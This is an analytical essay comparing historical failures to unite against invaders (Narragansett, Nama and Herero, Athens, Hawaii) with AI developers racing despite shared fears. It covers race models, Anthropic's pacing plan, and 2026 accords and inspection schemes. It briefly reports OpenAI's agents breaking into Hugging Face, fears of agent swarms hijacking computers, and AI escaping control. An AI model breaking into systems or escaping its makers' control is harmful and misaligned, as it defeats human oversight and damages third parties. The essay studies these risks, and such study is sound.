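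In the summer of 1643 Uncas attacked one of Miantonomi's relatives. Miantonomi asked whether the English would object if he made war on Uncas, and Winthrop told him to take his own course. Miantonomi attacked with nearly 1,000 men against Uncas's 300 or 400, and lost. He ran, but his coat of mail slowed him and his pursuers easily caught up. Two of his own captains then seized him and handed him to Uncas, hoping to save themselves, but Uncas killed both captains on the spot.

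Uncas took his prisoner, Miantonomi, to the English at Hartford and asked what to do with him. In September commissioners from four colonies met in Boston and decided that freeing him would be unsafe, but that they lacked sufficient grounds to execute him. They consulted five church elders, who all said he should die. The commissioners gave him back to Uncas, whose brother killed him with a hatchet on the road between Hartford and Windsor while Englishmen watched.

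The commissioners represented the kind of alliance that Miantonomi had wanted for his own side. In May 1643 Massachusetts, Plymouth, Connecticut and New Haven had formed the United Colonies of New England. One of the reasons given in their articles was that the natives "have of late combined themselves against us". The rumour of an Indian alliance therefore helped to unite the English colonies, even though the Indian alliance itself may never have amounted to much.

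The decisive failure was probably coordination, although the case is stronger for 1637 than for 1642. In 1642, Massachusetts privately judged itself to be in a very bad state for a war, which would have emptied its farms and ended its trade. Civil war was also about to cut off help from England. But Rhode Tour's *Canonicus and Miantonomi* puts the English population of southern New England at 20,000 by 1640, and Virginia had survived a surprise attack in 1622 that killed about a quarter of its colonists. The Pequots and Narragansetts together would have faced far fewer colonists in 1637. Tecumseh, the Shawnee leader who tried to unite many nations against the United States before the War of 1812, also started after the settlers had become very numerous.

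### Witbooi and the Mahareros

Germany claimed what is now Namibia in the 1880s, when it had hardly any soldiers there, and offered local leaders treaties of protection. Maharero, the paramount chief of the Herero, accepted one. On 30 May 1890 Hendrik Witbooi, a leader of the Nama people to the south, warned him in a letter that he would always regret handing his land and his right to govern it to white people, and that it would be like carrying the sun on his back.

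He was right, but he was also the man Maharero wanted protection from. HIPSA's *Die dagboek van Hendrik Witbooi* explains that Witbooi believed God had called him to unite the Nama and lead them to a promised land in the north. He had fought the Herero for years, so Maharero had little reason to give up a distant protector on the advice of a nearby enemy. Maharero died that October, and his son Samuel succeeded him. In June 1891 Witbooi wrote to Samuel asking why he had received no answer.

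They made peace in 1892 but did not become allies. When German troops attacked Witbooi's settlement at Hoornkrans the next year, Samuel stayed out of the war. Witbooi did well at first, and his force grew from about 200 men to 600 in six months, according to *The Witbooi*. But after a series of battles in the Naukluft mountains in 1894, he signed a conditional surrender, described in *The Hendrik Witbooi Papers*, edited by Lau and Heywood. He supported the Germans for the next ten years.

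In January 1904 the Herero went to war with Germany, and it was Samuel's turn to ask for help. He wrote two letters to Witbooi. In the second he urged, "Let us die fighting rather than die as a result of maltreatment" (quoted in Dierks, *The Colonial Period*). Neither letter reached Witbooi. Both ended up with Hermanus van Wyk, the leader of the Basters, a community of mixed African and European descent. Samuel had also asked van Wyk to join the war, but van Wyk refused and gave the letters to the Germans.

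Dierks argues that Samuel wrote the letters after the shooting had started, so they can't have been part of a joint plan and would have come late even if they had arrived. The Herero hadn't coordinated among themselves either. They started fighting at Okahandja on 12 January, at Omaruru on the 17th and at Otjimbingwe on the 23rd. Samuel also appealed to the Ovambo kingdoms in the north, but Finnish missionaries advised them to stay neutral, and only one king attacked the Germans. Meanwhile the German governor, Theodor Leutwein, hurried to make peace with another Nama group, the Bondelswarts, to avoid fighting on two fronts. One of his officers then disarmed a Nama community that had shown interest in helping the Herero.

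The Germans defeated the Herero at the Waterberg in August and drove the survivors into the desert. Witbooi's soldiers were on the German side, and what they saw convinced them that the Germans meant to wipe out all Africans. Witbooi turned on the Germans in October, but by then the Herero could no longer help him. According to South African History Online, German troops shot him near Vaalgras a year later, on 29 October 1905, and he died of the wound. Samuel escaped to British territory with about 1,000 people. Historians now class the German campaign as genocide.

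Hillebrecht points out in *Hendrik Witbooi and Samuel Maharero* that each man fought both for the Germans and against them. When Witbooi resisted in 1893, Samuel stood aside, and when Samuel resisted in 1904, Witbooi helped the Germans. Each could remember this when deciding whether to trust the other.

In 1890 the decisive failure was coordination. Germany had only a few dozen soldiers in the colony, and its government still doubted that the colony was worth the money. By 1904 correcting any one failure would probably not have saved the Herero. Germany had 766 soldiers there when the war began, according to the introduction to *Letter from Samuel Maharero, Paramount Chief of the Herero People* (1904), and the Herero came close to beating Leutwein on their own in April. With Witbooi's help they might well have won the first few months. But Germany sent another 14,000 men, and it had reprimanded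 Leutwein for trying to negotiate. To succeed, a joint rising would have needed some way to stop those reinforcements or change the German government's mind.

### Athens and Thebes

The Greek cities had much longer to combine. Philip II became ruler of Macedon, to the north of Greece, in 359 BC and came into conflict with Athens two years later, as the University of Vermont's *The First Philippic* explains. In 351 the orator Demosthenes told the Athenian assembly that it had the fleet, the soldiers and the money to deal with Philip, but had never used them properly. He wanted the Athenians to get ahead of events, and *Philippic 1*, in J. H. Vince's translation, compares them to an untrained boxer who clutches at the place where the last blow landed. They voted to send an expedition to the Chersonese when they heard Philip was there, and to Thermopylae when they heard he was there instead.

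Demosthenes was still asking ten years later, in the Third Philippic of 341 (*The Public Orations of Demosthenes, volume 2*). Philip had destroyed Olynthus, an ally of Athens, in 348 and had invaded Epirus, in the west, late in 343. Demosthenes complained that the Greeks were watching Philip as they might watch a hailstorm, each hoping it would fall on somebody else and none trying to stop it.

Athens most needed Thebes as an ally, because Thebes had a strong army and lay on the road from Macedon. But the two cities had backed opposite sides in a long war in central Greece, with Thebes on Philip's side. They came to terms only after Philip seized Elatea, a few days' march from Athens, in the autumn of 339. Demosthenes went to Thebes and offered an alliance in which Athens would pay most of the cost. In August 338 Philip beat the two cities and their allies at Chaeronea, and the Greek cities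 lost their independence in foreign affairs.

The armies at Chaeronea were similar in size, so the alliance still had a chance. But Philip had been much easier to stop when Demosthenes began warning about him. In 352 an Athenian force had turned him back at the pass of Thermopylae without a battle. If Athens and Thebes had combined in those years, they could probably have contained him by holding the pass. They did act together in the end, so they failed mainly because they took so long to agree.

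### Distrust and free-riding

Old grudges explain much of this, but allies can fail to combine even without them. In a hypothetical case, five polities (peoples, cities or states) face the same invader, and all are certain it is coming. Any four could defeat it together, and victory would be worth 10 to each polity, including one that stayed at home. Each polity that joins the alliance loses 4, whether or not the alliance wins.

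A polity that joins changes the outcome only if exactly three of the other four join too. If fewer join, the invader wins anyway, and if all four join, they win without its help. A polity loses 4 by joining, whatever the outcome, and gains 10 from victory, so it benefits from joining only if the chance that exactly three others join is above 40%. If each of the others independently joins with probability p, that chance is 4 × p³ × (1 − p).

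| Chance that each of the others joins | Fewer than three join | Exactly three join | All four join | Average gain from joining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.25 | 0.06 | −1.5 |
| 0.8 | 0.18 | 0.41 | 0.41 | +0.1 |
| 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.29 | 0.66 | −1.1 |

If each of the other polities has a 0.5 chance of joining, the polity stays out from distrust, expecting too few of them to join. If the chance is 0.9, it free-rides because it expects the others to win without it. Joining is worthwhile only if the chance is between about 0.68 and 0.82, and even then the gain is small. Better evidence about the invader would make no difference, because all five polities are already certain of the danger.

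Distrust and free-riding need different remedies. A polity that distrusts the others needs assurance, such as a treaty that binds nobody until four have signed. But more assurance would make a free-rider less willing to join, because what it needs is a reason to contribute. Suppose the invader is stronger and all five polities are needed, so nobody can gain by free-riding. If each of the others joins with probability 0.9, the chance that all four do is 66%, and joining is now worthwhile. If the probability is 0.5, the chance is only 6%, and distrust keeps everyone at home as before. AI companies that think they should all slow down can have both problems.

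The English colonies adopted written articles to deal with distrust and free-riding. Any six of the eight commissioners could commit all four colonies to a war, and the commissioners set quotas of 150 men for Massachusetts, 30 each for Plymouth and Connecticut and 25 for New Haven. Sharing a religion and leaving out neighbours they disapproved of also helped. Miantonomi, by contrast, had to visit each people in secret and couldn't punish any that stayed out.

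Colonised peoples often faced worse odds than the five polities. They could lose everything by joining a rising that failed, as the Pequots had found, so they had to trust one another even more before it made sense to fight. A people could also gain more by helping the invader than by joining a successful rising. Aleksandrov argues that Uncas's strategy was extremely successful. The Mohegans gave up the right to make war on their own but kept their core territory and stayed independent in most matters throughout Uncas's life. An alliance that depends on secrecy is especially vulnerable to such defections, because it can collapse if just one member decides it would gain more by helping the enemy.

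### When nobody knows how much is enough

The five polities at least know that four of them will be enough, whereas Miantonomi could not have known how many nations he needed. The economists Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg have studied how this kind of uncertainty affects cooperation, with climate change in mind.

*Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012) describes an experiment in which students in groups of ten received money to spend on chips for a common pool. Each player could buy ten chips at €0.10 each and ten more at €1 each. Every chip in the pool paid €0.05 to each member of the group, less than the price of even the cheap chips. But if the pool fell short of a threshold, a catastrophe would cost every player €15. The players could propose a target for the group and pledge how much they would give, but the pledges were not binding.

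Some groups knew that the threshold was 150 chips. Others knew only that it was between 100 and 200, with every number equally likely. Knowing the threshold made it "virtually assured" that players would act together to avoid the catastrophe, according to the paper's abstract. This held even when they were unsure how much they would lose. When they did not know the threshold, cooperation collapsed. They pledged less than the targets they had proposed, then gave less than they had pledged.

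The payoffs explain why. If a group has 149 chips and needs 150, one more chip costs €1 and saves the buyer €15. Barrett, in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes*, writes that in such a case "nature herself enforces an agreement". But if the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, an extra chip in that range cuts the chance of catastrophe by only about one percentage point. That is worth €0.15 to the buyer, or €0.20 with the ordinary return, which is less than the €1 the chip costs. Because the same chip is worth €2 to the group of ten, all the players would be better off if everybody paid, but each does best by leaving the others to pay.

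A better forecast could solve this problem, but only if it narrowed the range of possible thresholds enough. Barrett and Dannenberg predicted that groups would cooperate if the range was below a certain width and fail if it was above it. Their second experiment, in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, strongly supported this. With the payoffs above, the cutoff is about 16 chips. Halving the range from 100 chips to 50 would raise the value of an extra €1 chip to its buyer from €0.20 to €0.35, so selfish players would still refuse to buy it. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* discusses early signs of an approaching threshold as a possible remedy. By the same arithmetic, such signs would have to narrow the range a great deal.

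The players were students competing for small sums, with equal stakes and no history of violence between them. Real governments can watch what their partners do and respond over many years, which may help them cooperate. But they also have to agree on who should contribute more, which the players didn't have to do. The experiments best support the narrower claim that people who are sure a catastrophe is possible may still do too little because they don't know how much would prevent it.

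### Divided at home

So far each people or city has counted as a single decision maker, but Athens decided by public vote, and its leaders disagreed about Philip for years. The political scientist Randall Schweller has tried to explain why states like this respond weakly to threats, when the standard balance-of-power theory predicts that they will arm or look for allies. *Unanswered Threats* (2004) uses the word "underbalancing" for cases in which states miss a dangerous threat, choose not to react to it, or respond in "paltry and imprudent ways". Resnick's (2007) review of Schweller's later book quotes him as saying that the last of these, the weak response, is the most typical.

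Schweller looks for the explanation in domestic politics. The publisher's summary of his book, also called *Unanswered Threats*, lists four factors: elite consensus, elite cohesion, social cohesion, and the vulnerability of the government or regime. Elite consensus is how far leaders agree on the threat and what to do about it, and elite cohesion depends on how deeply they are split into factions. Preparing for war means raising taxes and sending people to fight. A leader who proposes this without broad support may lose power over it and will get little credit if the danger never arrives, so it is safer to do something small. Schweller tested the theory on Britain and France between the world wars, among other cases, and concluded that fragmented states with politically constrained leaders are the most likely to underbalance.

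Much of this fits Athens, though it isn't one of his cases. There was no consensus about Philip. In 346 the writer Isocrates publicly invited him to lead the Greeks in a war against Persia. The leaders were also split into factions. Demosthenes prosecuted his rival Aeschines for taking Philip's bribes, and a jury acquitted Aeschines in 343. An Athenian who heard Demosthenes warn about Philip could reasonably wonder how much of the warning came from his rivalry with Aeschines. Politicians also had reason to be cautious about funding the war. Surplus revenue went into a fund that paid for citizens' festival tickets, and when Apollodorus proposed spending it on the war in about 348, a court fined him. The assembly didn't agree to use the money for war until 339.

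Other parts of the theory fit less well. Athens was fairly cohesive and in no danger of civil war. When Demosthenes gave his first speech against Philip, the city had just lost an expensive war against some of its own allies, so some of its caution may have been sensible. Schweller's term also covers failures with different remedies. Isocrates did not believe that Philip was a threat to Greece, a failure of perception that more evidence might have corrected. The citizens who voted for expeditions and then failed to man them seem to have believed the warning, but many of them wanted somebody else to do the fighting.

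A united Athens would still have needed Thebes. But Athens's divisions made it a less attractive ally, because the Thebans had to consider whether the assembly's next vote would undo its last one. In the five-polity example, a partner this divided might have a 0.5 chance of turning up.

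## Coordination: why AI developers who accept the warning keep competing

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher at Anthropic, announced on X that he was resigning and leaving the AI industry. He had spent three years working on pretraining, in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. He started at OpenAI and then moved to Anthropic, which he had thought was more cautious. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote, and he accused both of racing to build AI that could improve itself until it surpassed people. According to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight.

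The next day Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on making AI systems do what their makers intend, wrote that Coxon was correct. He put the chance that AI would kill everyone within a decade at more than 10%, as Stanciuc reported in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026). This is his personal estimate, and other researchers would give much lower figures. He considered the risk from current models low. He thought Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for controlling superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and was "not clearly on track" to have one.

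In The Straits Times' *'They're playing with our lives'* (2026), Coxon said that Anthropic understood the stakes but was "locked in a race to get there first" because its people believed nobody else would act responsibly. He didn't doubt his colleagues' sincerity, but he thought no company could safely build such a system unless governments stepped in or the developers slowed down together. Later that month, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay that also called for a coordinated slowdown.

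All three therefore thought the danger was serious, and Coxon and Amodei wanted much the same thing from governments. They disagreed about what to do in the meantime. Coxon quit, while Hubinger and Amodei stayed and kept building. A better forecast of the danger might not have settled the disagreement, because much of it was about how other companies would behave.

If they are right about the danger, their dispute looks more like a failure to coordinate than a failure to recognize it, although Hubinger's admission leaves open whether the developers could succeed even if they worked together. A joint slowdown would help only if somebody used the time to find the plan that Anthropic lacks.

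### A model of the race

*Racing to the precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models how people who understand a danger can still race towards it. In the model, several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team gets a random capability, then chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Safety takes time, so a team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended. If the winner chose 0.7, there is a 30% chance of a disaster that ruins everyone.

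A team values its own safe victory at 1 and a disaster at 0. How much it values a rival's safe victory depends on how much it minds losing, which the paper calls enmity. At an enmity of 0, a team is just as happy if a rival wins safely, so it has no reason to cut corners. At 1, a rival's safe victory is as bad as a disaster. At 0.5, it is worth half as much as the team's own.

Suppose two teams with an enmity of 0.5 know each other's capabilities, and one is ahead by 0.1. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.6, the follower can win by choosing just under 0.5. Winning this way is worth nearly 0.5 to the follower, whereas letting the leader win is worth only 0.3 (0.6 × 0.5). So the follower cuts its safety, and the leader has to cut its own to stay ahead. This continues until the leader reaches 0.2. The follower would then have to go below 0.1 to win, which is worth less to it than the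 0.1 it gets by letting the leader win.

The chance of disaster is therefore 80%, even though both teams know exactly how dangerous the race is. In general, the highest safety level the leader can maintain is its lead divided by the enmity, up to 1. A lead of 0.5 would have let the leader be completely safe.

In the paper's strangest result, knowing more about capabilities can give teams a reason to cut safety. Suppose the same two teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, except that it is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. If both choose complete safety, each has a 50% chance of winning and an average payoff of 0.75. A team that cut its safety to 0.9 would win about 60% of the time, but the added risk of disaster would lower its average payoff slightly, to 0.74, so neither team cuts. If they knew that only 0.05 separated them, however, the same cut would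 guarantee victory for the follower, which would otherwise be certain to lose.

The table gives the average chance of disaster when each team has chosen its best safety level, given what the others are doing.

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

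Armstrong and colleagues concluded that the danger rises as the teams learn more about themselves and one another. These figures support only part of that. In every row, the risk is lowest when teams know neither their own capabilities nor their rivals'. But once teams know their own, learning their rivals' can reduce the risk, because a team that sees it is far ahead can be careful and still win. Real AI companies are near the right-hand column, since they sell their models and anyone can test them. The leading companies are also close in capability, which makes their race more dangerous.

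The percentages are not forecasts, because the model simplifies the race. Each team chooses once, and a single winner takes everything. Real companies release new AI systems every few months and can respond to what their rivals do. They can also sign agreements, and governments can punish them. Safety doesn't always slow a company down either, because some customers and researchers prefer a careful one. Most importantly, no team in the model can see how careful its rivals are before it chooses, so it can't offer to be careful if they are careful too. Most proposals for slowing AI down would require that kind of offer.

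### Whether a careful company should stay in

Anthropic once promised to halt development of its models if it could not control their risks, but it removed that pledge from its safety policy in February 2026. According to The Straits Times, the company argued that if it paused alone, less cautious rivals would dominate the industry and make it less safe.

This argument can be right. If three companies are equally likely to build the first very powerful AI, and one has a safety level of 0.9 while the other two have 0.6, the chance of disaster is 30%. If the careful company drops out and nothing else changes, the chance rises to 40%. But the other two might feel less pressure to rush with one fewer competitor. If they raised their safety levels above 0.7, the careful company would have made the world safer by leaving. We can't tell from the 2013 model which outcome is more likely. In its examples,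 fewer teams means less risk, but all its teams follow the same rule, so the examples don't show what happens when an unusually careful team leaves.

So it matters whether a careful company makes its rivals more careful or just faster. Amodei thinks it makes them more careful, and he calls this a "race to the top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had attracted them. After a few recruits have done this, he writes, the other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. They can also copy safety techniques that Anthropic publishes. He concedes that Anthropic has more of this influence when it is in the lead, and that its lead also speeds up the whole field.

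Amodei is describing his own company's success, and testimony from its competitors would be more convincing. His examples also involve practices that help a company hire. A practice that delays a company by months is a harder test, because rivals who refuse to copy it gain ground.

By September he no longer thought that setting an example was enough. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he wrote that AI had been improving drastically faster since the summer because it was helping to build its successors. The OpenAI-Hugging Face incident also changed his mind. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents could take over the internet by hijacking huge numbers of computers, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars. He proposed pacing, which means slowing gains in capability so that safety work can keep up, without halting development.

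The plan had three steps:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators permanent access, similar to an employee's, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify compliance.

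Anthropic committed to the first step immediately. The second needs government help, partly because competition law can stop rival companies from agreeing to hold back their products. In November, Amodei added five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, pacing, and a speed limit on AI that improves itself.

Anthropic also adopted its own speed limit. It will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help improve the next one, and it is delaying the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, according to Parekh's newsletter *AI* (2026). Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. The difference is roughly what one would expect from a company that would accept a long delay if its rivals did too but fears falling behind if it waits alone. Anthropic is like one of the five polities that would join an alliance if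 enough others did.

Coxon's objection still applies to much of this. Any company can believe that it is the responsible one and must keep going because the others are worse, and if they all believe this, none of them will stop. Stanciuc calls this a trap, in which nobody feels able to stop because the lead would pass to whoever worries least.

Another objection is that Anthropic decides for itself when the danger has become too great. Amodei writes that the company would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. But this promise is looser than the one Anthropic dropped in February, and the company has a strong financial reason to remain optimistic. Basu cites a Reuters report that Anthropic's leaked prospectus laid out a path to a valuation of more than $2 trillion, while warning investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

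Amodei could reply that Coxon has given up most of his influence over what Anthropic builds, whereas a chief executive who asks for limits on his own products is hard for governments to ignore. That is a good reason for some worried people to stay, but only as long as they use their position to get rules that bind everyone. It doesn't justify going as fast as possible until those rules arrive. Companies have more freedom to slow down than the word "trap" suggests. OpenAI halted training of its latest models for two weeks in August, and investors didn't punish Anthropic for its delay. Its shares were up about 8% in early trading on the day it announced the new measures. But both delays were short, and neither shows that a company could afford to stop for a year.

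### What winning would bring

Amodei also rejects stopping because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. Many people in Washington agree. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), a news report on ChinaTechNews, notes that President Trump was reluctant to add guardrails in September because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) that governments that reason this way misjudge what they would gain by winning. The usual case for racing assumes that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage, but the same assumption makes the race more dangerous. A rival that is about to lose would have a strong reason to attack or sabotage the leader before it finishes. A system powerful enough to defeat another great power would also be very dangerous if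 its makers lost control of it, and hurrying makes that more likely. Even if they kept control, a handful of people would hold enough power to threaten democracy in their own country.

They conclude that the two countries are in a trust dilemma, in which each would rather hold back if it is confident that the other will too. Reassurance can solve this problem, but it doesn't help in a prisoner's dilemma, where each side does better by racing whatever the other side does.

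The argument works only on leaders who believe that AI might escape control or that a rival might attack. A president who thinks both dangers are exaggerated will still want superintelligence. That would be a perception failure, even if the president's own scientists were all convinced of the dangers. Superintelligence is also hard to separate from the ordinary AI that makes an economy richer and an army more effective. A country can reasonably want a lead in ordinary AI, and nobody knows exactly how far it can develop that AI before it gets superintelligence.

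Katzke and Futerman only need to show that leading alone is worth less than holding back together. If there is anything like a 10% chance that everyone dies, that is much easier to defend than the claim that winning is worthless.

### Who is bound

Companies and governments tried several times to coordinate in the second half of 2026. An agreement is more useful to a nervous party if it specifies who must do what, if someone can check compliance, and if cheating has consequences.

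| Attempt | Who is bound | Who verifies | What a breach costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees' letter, July | Nobody | Nobody | Nothing |
| White House Accord, September | Six companies | Outside auditors, who report to each company's board | No legal penalty |
| US-China incident channel, September | Two governments | No public arrangement | No public penalty |
| Paris Call, November | Six countries and ten companies | Outside testers, "where appropriate" | There are no common risk limits to breach |

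The letter asked the US government to support a coordinated slowdown in the most advanced AI. More than 1,000 people in the industry, including Amodei, signed it. The signers did not promise to do anything themselves, but a letter like this can still help people in the position of the students in the smoky room, because each signer learns that many others are worried too.

Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its terms. Each company should monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended. A separate internal team should check that this monitoring works, and an outside auditor then checks it again. An independent committee of the board receives all the reports. The companies also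 agreed to meet regularly to set standards.

These controls are sensible, and a working version of them might have caught OpenAI's agents earlier, but they do much less to stop a race. Each company's auditor reports to that company's own board, so a company that complies may never learn whether its rivals have. The controls also don't limit how fast the companies develop AI, so all six could comply fully and still compete as hard as before.

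Trump called the accord morally binding. His adviser David Sacks treated it as proof that the companies were taking responsibility, but Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", as Basu reported. Two months later, Amodei warned that big technology companies should not be trusted to regulate themselves, according to Stanton's *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (2026). Legislation could bind companies that refuse to sign an accord, and Democrats, who take control of Congress in January, are more open to passing a law. But an American law would not stop Chinese developers from continuing.

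The incident channel does include China. Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to it during Xi's visit to Washington in September, along with a regular dialogue about the risks and benefits of AI. The American statement calls the subject "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, while the Chinese one calls it "AI" (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that, as of 17 November, neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel, what kind of incident they would have to report, or what either side should do after an alert.

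A channel like this could still prevent a war. If Chinese AI agents broke into an American power company as OpenAI's broke into Hugging Face, American officials might mistake it for an attack by the Chinese government, and a prompt call from Beijing could stop them from retaliating. According to EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche made a similar point in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, comparing the channel to Cold War contacts between Washington and Moscow. He also warned that the two countries still have no shared idea of which incidents deserve a call.

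Even if the US-China dialogue on AI works well, it won't slow the race. On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. But the dialogue includes no commitment to slow development (*US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China*, 2026). A week after Xi's visit, Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety (The Star, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*, 2026).

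The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security followed on 9 November. Its signatories included France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. They promised to share alerts about serious incidents, but The Next Web reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) that the text contains no deadlines. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Even if the signatories had promised to slow down, they would still have had to worry about some of their most important competitors, which would not have made that promise.

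### Why checking helps

A country that wants to hold back on AI has to consider what happens if its rival cheats. Suppose two countries each get a payoff of 8 if both hold back and 2 if both race. If only one races, it gets 10 and the other gets 0. In this prisoner's dilemma, each country gains 2 by racing, whatever the other does, so neither would hold back even if it fully trusted the other to do so.

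Now suppose that inspectors catch a cheater 75% of the time, early enough for the other country to start racing again, in which case both get 2. A country that cheats on a faithful partner now averages only 4 (a quarter of 10 plus three quarters of 2), so it does better to hold back and get 8. A country that holds back while its partner cheats averages 1.5 instead of 0. A country therefore no longer needs to be sure of its partner, because holding back is the better choice if it thinks there is more than an 11% chance that the partner will do the same.

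The second row of the table shows what happens if Katzke and Futerman are right and the country that wins the race gets only 5.

| Value of racing while the other holds back | Trust needed without inspectors | Trust needed with inspectors |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | No amount is enough | More than 11% |
| 5 | More than 40% | More than 9% |

Inspection lets each country hold back for as long as it sees the other doing the same, and change course if the other cheats. Neither country has to like the other or believe what it says. The ability to check is a large part of what Miantonomi lacked, since he couldn't know which nations would fight until the day came.

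However, inspections could increase the risk if they reveal how capable each company's models are. In the 2013 model, teams that learned about their capabilities often took more risks, and an inspector who revealed that two companies were nearly level could make both of them hurry. A company needs to know whether its rivals are keeping to the agreement, which inspectors can report without revealing how good the rivals' models are. For instance, evaluators could confirm that a company had waited 60 days before using a new model to build the next one, and keep the model's test scores to themselves.

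Arms control offers a precedent. After the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1987 to scrap their intermediate-range missiles, each kept inspectors at the gates of one of the other's missile factories, the Americans at Votkinsk in Russia and the Soviets at Magna in Utah. The inspectors checked departing vehicles large enough to carry a banned missile, but had no general right to go inside and study how the other side built its rockets.

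AI is harder to inspect than missiles. A missile has to leave the factory on a large vehicle, but a finished AI model is a set of files that somebody can copy. Training the most advanced models is easier to spot, because it takes huge data centres full of specialised chips that use a lot of electricity. But inspectors who can see that a data centre is busy still don't know what it is doing, so Amodei's plan puts evaluators inside the companies.

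He compares them to the supervisors inside large banks. The comparison is useful but overstates their power, because bank supervisors work for a regulator that can punish the bank. METR, which he names as a possible evaluator, has no such power, and it could investigate the Hugging Face incident only because OpenAI gave it access. Permanent access would be a big improvement, especially if the evaluators could report a breach to a government or the other companies without asking permission. Inside a Chinese company, they would also need Beijing's consent, and neither government has publicly offered anything close to that.

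Inspectors also have to catch a cheater while the other side can still respond. A country that learns of its rival's cheating three months late may be able to catch up if AI is improving slowly. But if each generation of AI is helping to build the next, the rival may already be too far ahead. Companies and governments may therefore find it easier to make a verifiable agreement now than after AI starts improving much faster.

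## Capacity: Hawaii and the Ndebele kingdom had no response that worked

An agreement to act is useful only if some action would work. Capacity is the set of actions that would succeed if the threatened people took them. It has five sources. Force is the most obvious, but a weak country can sometimes also use money to pay a stronger one to leave it alone, legal standing to hold it to a treaty, strong outside allies that will object, or control over something the stronger country needs.

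A country can have several of the five parts and still have no action that works. A treaty, for example, protects a country only if someone would act against whoever broke it. Two nineteenth-century kingdoms had some of the parts, and their rulers used them with some skill, but both ended up with no way to resist. Hawaii stayed independent for more than fifty years after a clear warning. The Ndebele kingdom, in what is now Zimbabwe, lasted five years after its king signed away his mineral rights.

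### David Malo's warning

On 18 August 1837 David Malo, a Hawaiian scholar and royal adviser, wrote to Kīnaʻu, who governed Hawaii alongside its young king, and to Mataio Kekūanāoʻa, the governor of Oʻahu. He told them that when a big wave comes in, large fish arrive from the dark ocean and devour the small fish of the shallows. White men's ships had now come from powerful countries, he wrote, and the people of those countries knew that Hawaiians were few and their country was small. "They will eat us up," he warned, in the translation printed in Punahou Bulletin's *David (Davida) Malo*. He urged Kīnaʻu to gather the chiefs so they could learn more about how the world was changing.

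The letter is good evidence because Malo wrote it himself, dated it and sent it to people who could act on it. He also had relevant experience. In October 1827, according to University of Hawaiʻi at Mānoa's *October 24, 1827*, the governor of Maui detained an English whaling captain who refused to send back women from his ship, and the crew started firing cannon. That December, Malo described the chiefs' struggles with this captain and other foreigners in a letter listed in Hawaiian Mission Houses' *Malo*. A few weeks before he wrote about the fish, a British naval captain sent men to seize a ship at Honolulu and bring ashore two Catholic priests whom the kingdom had expelled. According to University of Hawaiʻi at Mānoa's *October 23, 1837*, the British captain and a French captain pressed the king to let the priests stay, but the king still refused after several long conferences.

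The king's refusal did not last long. In 1839 another French captain threatened to attack Honolulu unless the kingdom gave Catholics freedom of worship and handed over $20,000 as a guarantee of good behaviour. The kingdom had no navy, so it gave in.

Hawaii's rulers then tried to make their country the kind of state that Europeans signed treaties with. King Kamehameha III issued a constitution in 1840, and Malo sat for Maui in the first elected house. In 1842 the king sent envoys to Washington, London and Paris to ask for recognition. That December, President John Tyler told Congress that the United States would object if another power took the islands.

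While the envoys were away, a British captain, Lord George Paulet, threatened to open fire on Honolulu. The king ceded the islands under protest in February 1843 and appealed to London. In July Paulet's superior, Rear Admiral Richard Thomas, arrived and returned the islands to the king. On 28 November Britain and France recognised Hawaii as independent and promised each other never to take possession of it. The United States also recognised Hawaii but did not join the promise.

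So legal standing and outside allies protected Hawaii when force could not. The appeal against Paulet worked because Thomas could give him orders, and because Britain did not want the islands enough to quarrel with its rivals over them. Each of the three powers preferred an independent Hawaii to one that belonged to a rival. This protection depended on their rivalry, and Hawaii could not control how long the rivalry lasted.

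### How Hawaii lost the means to resist

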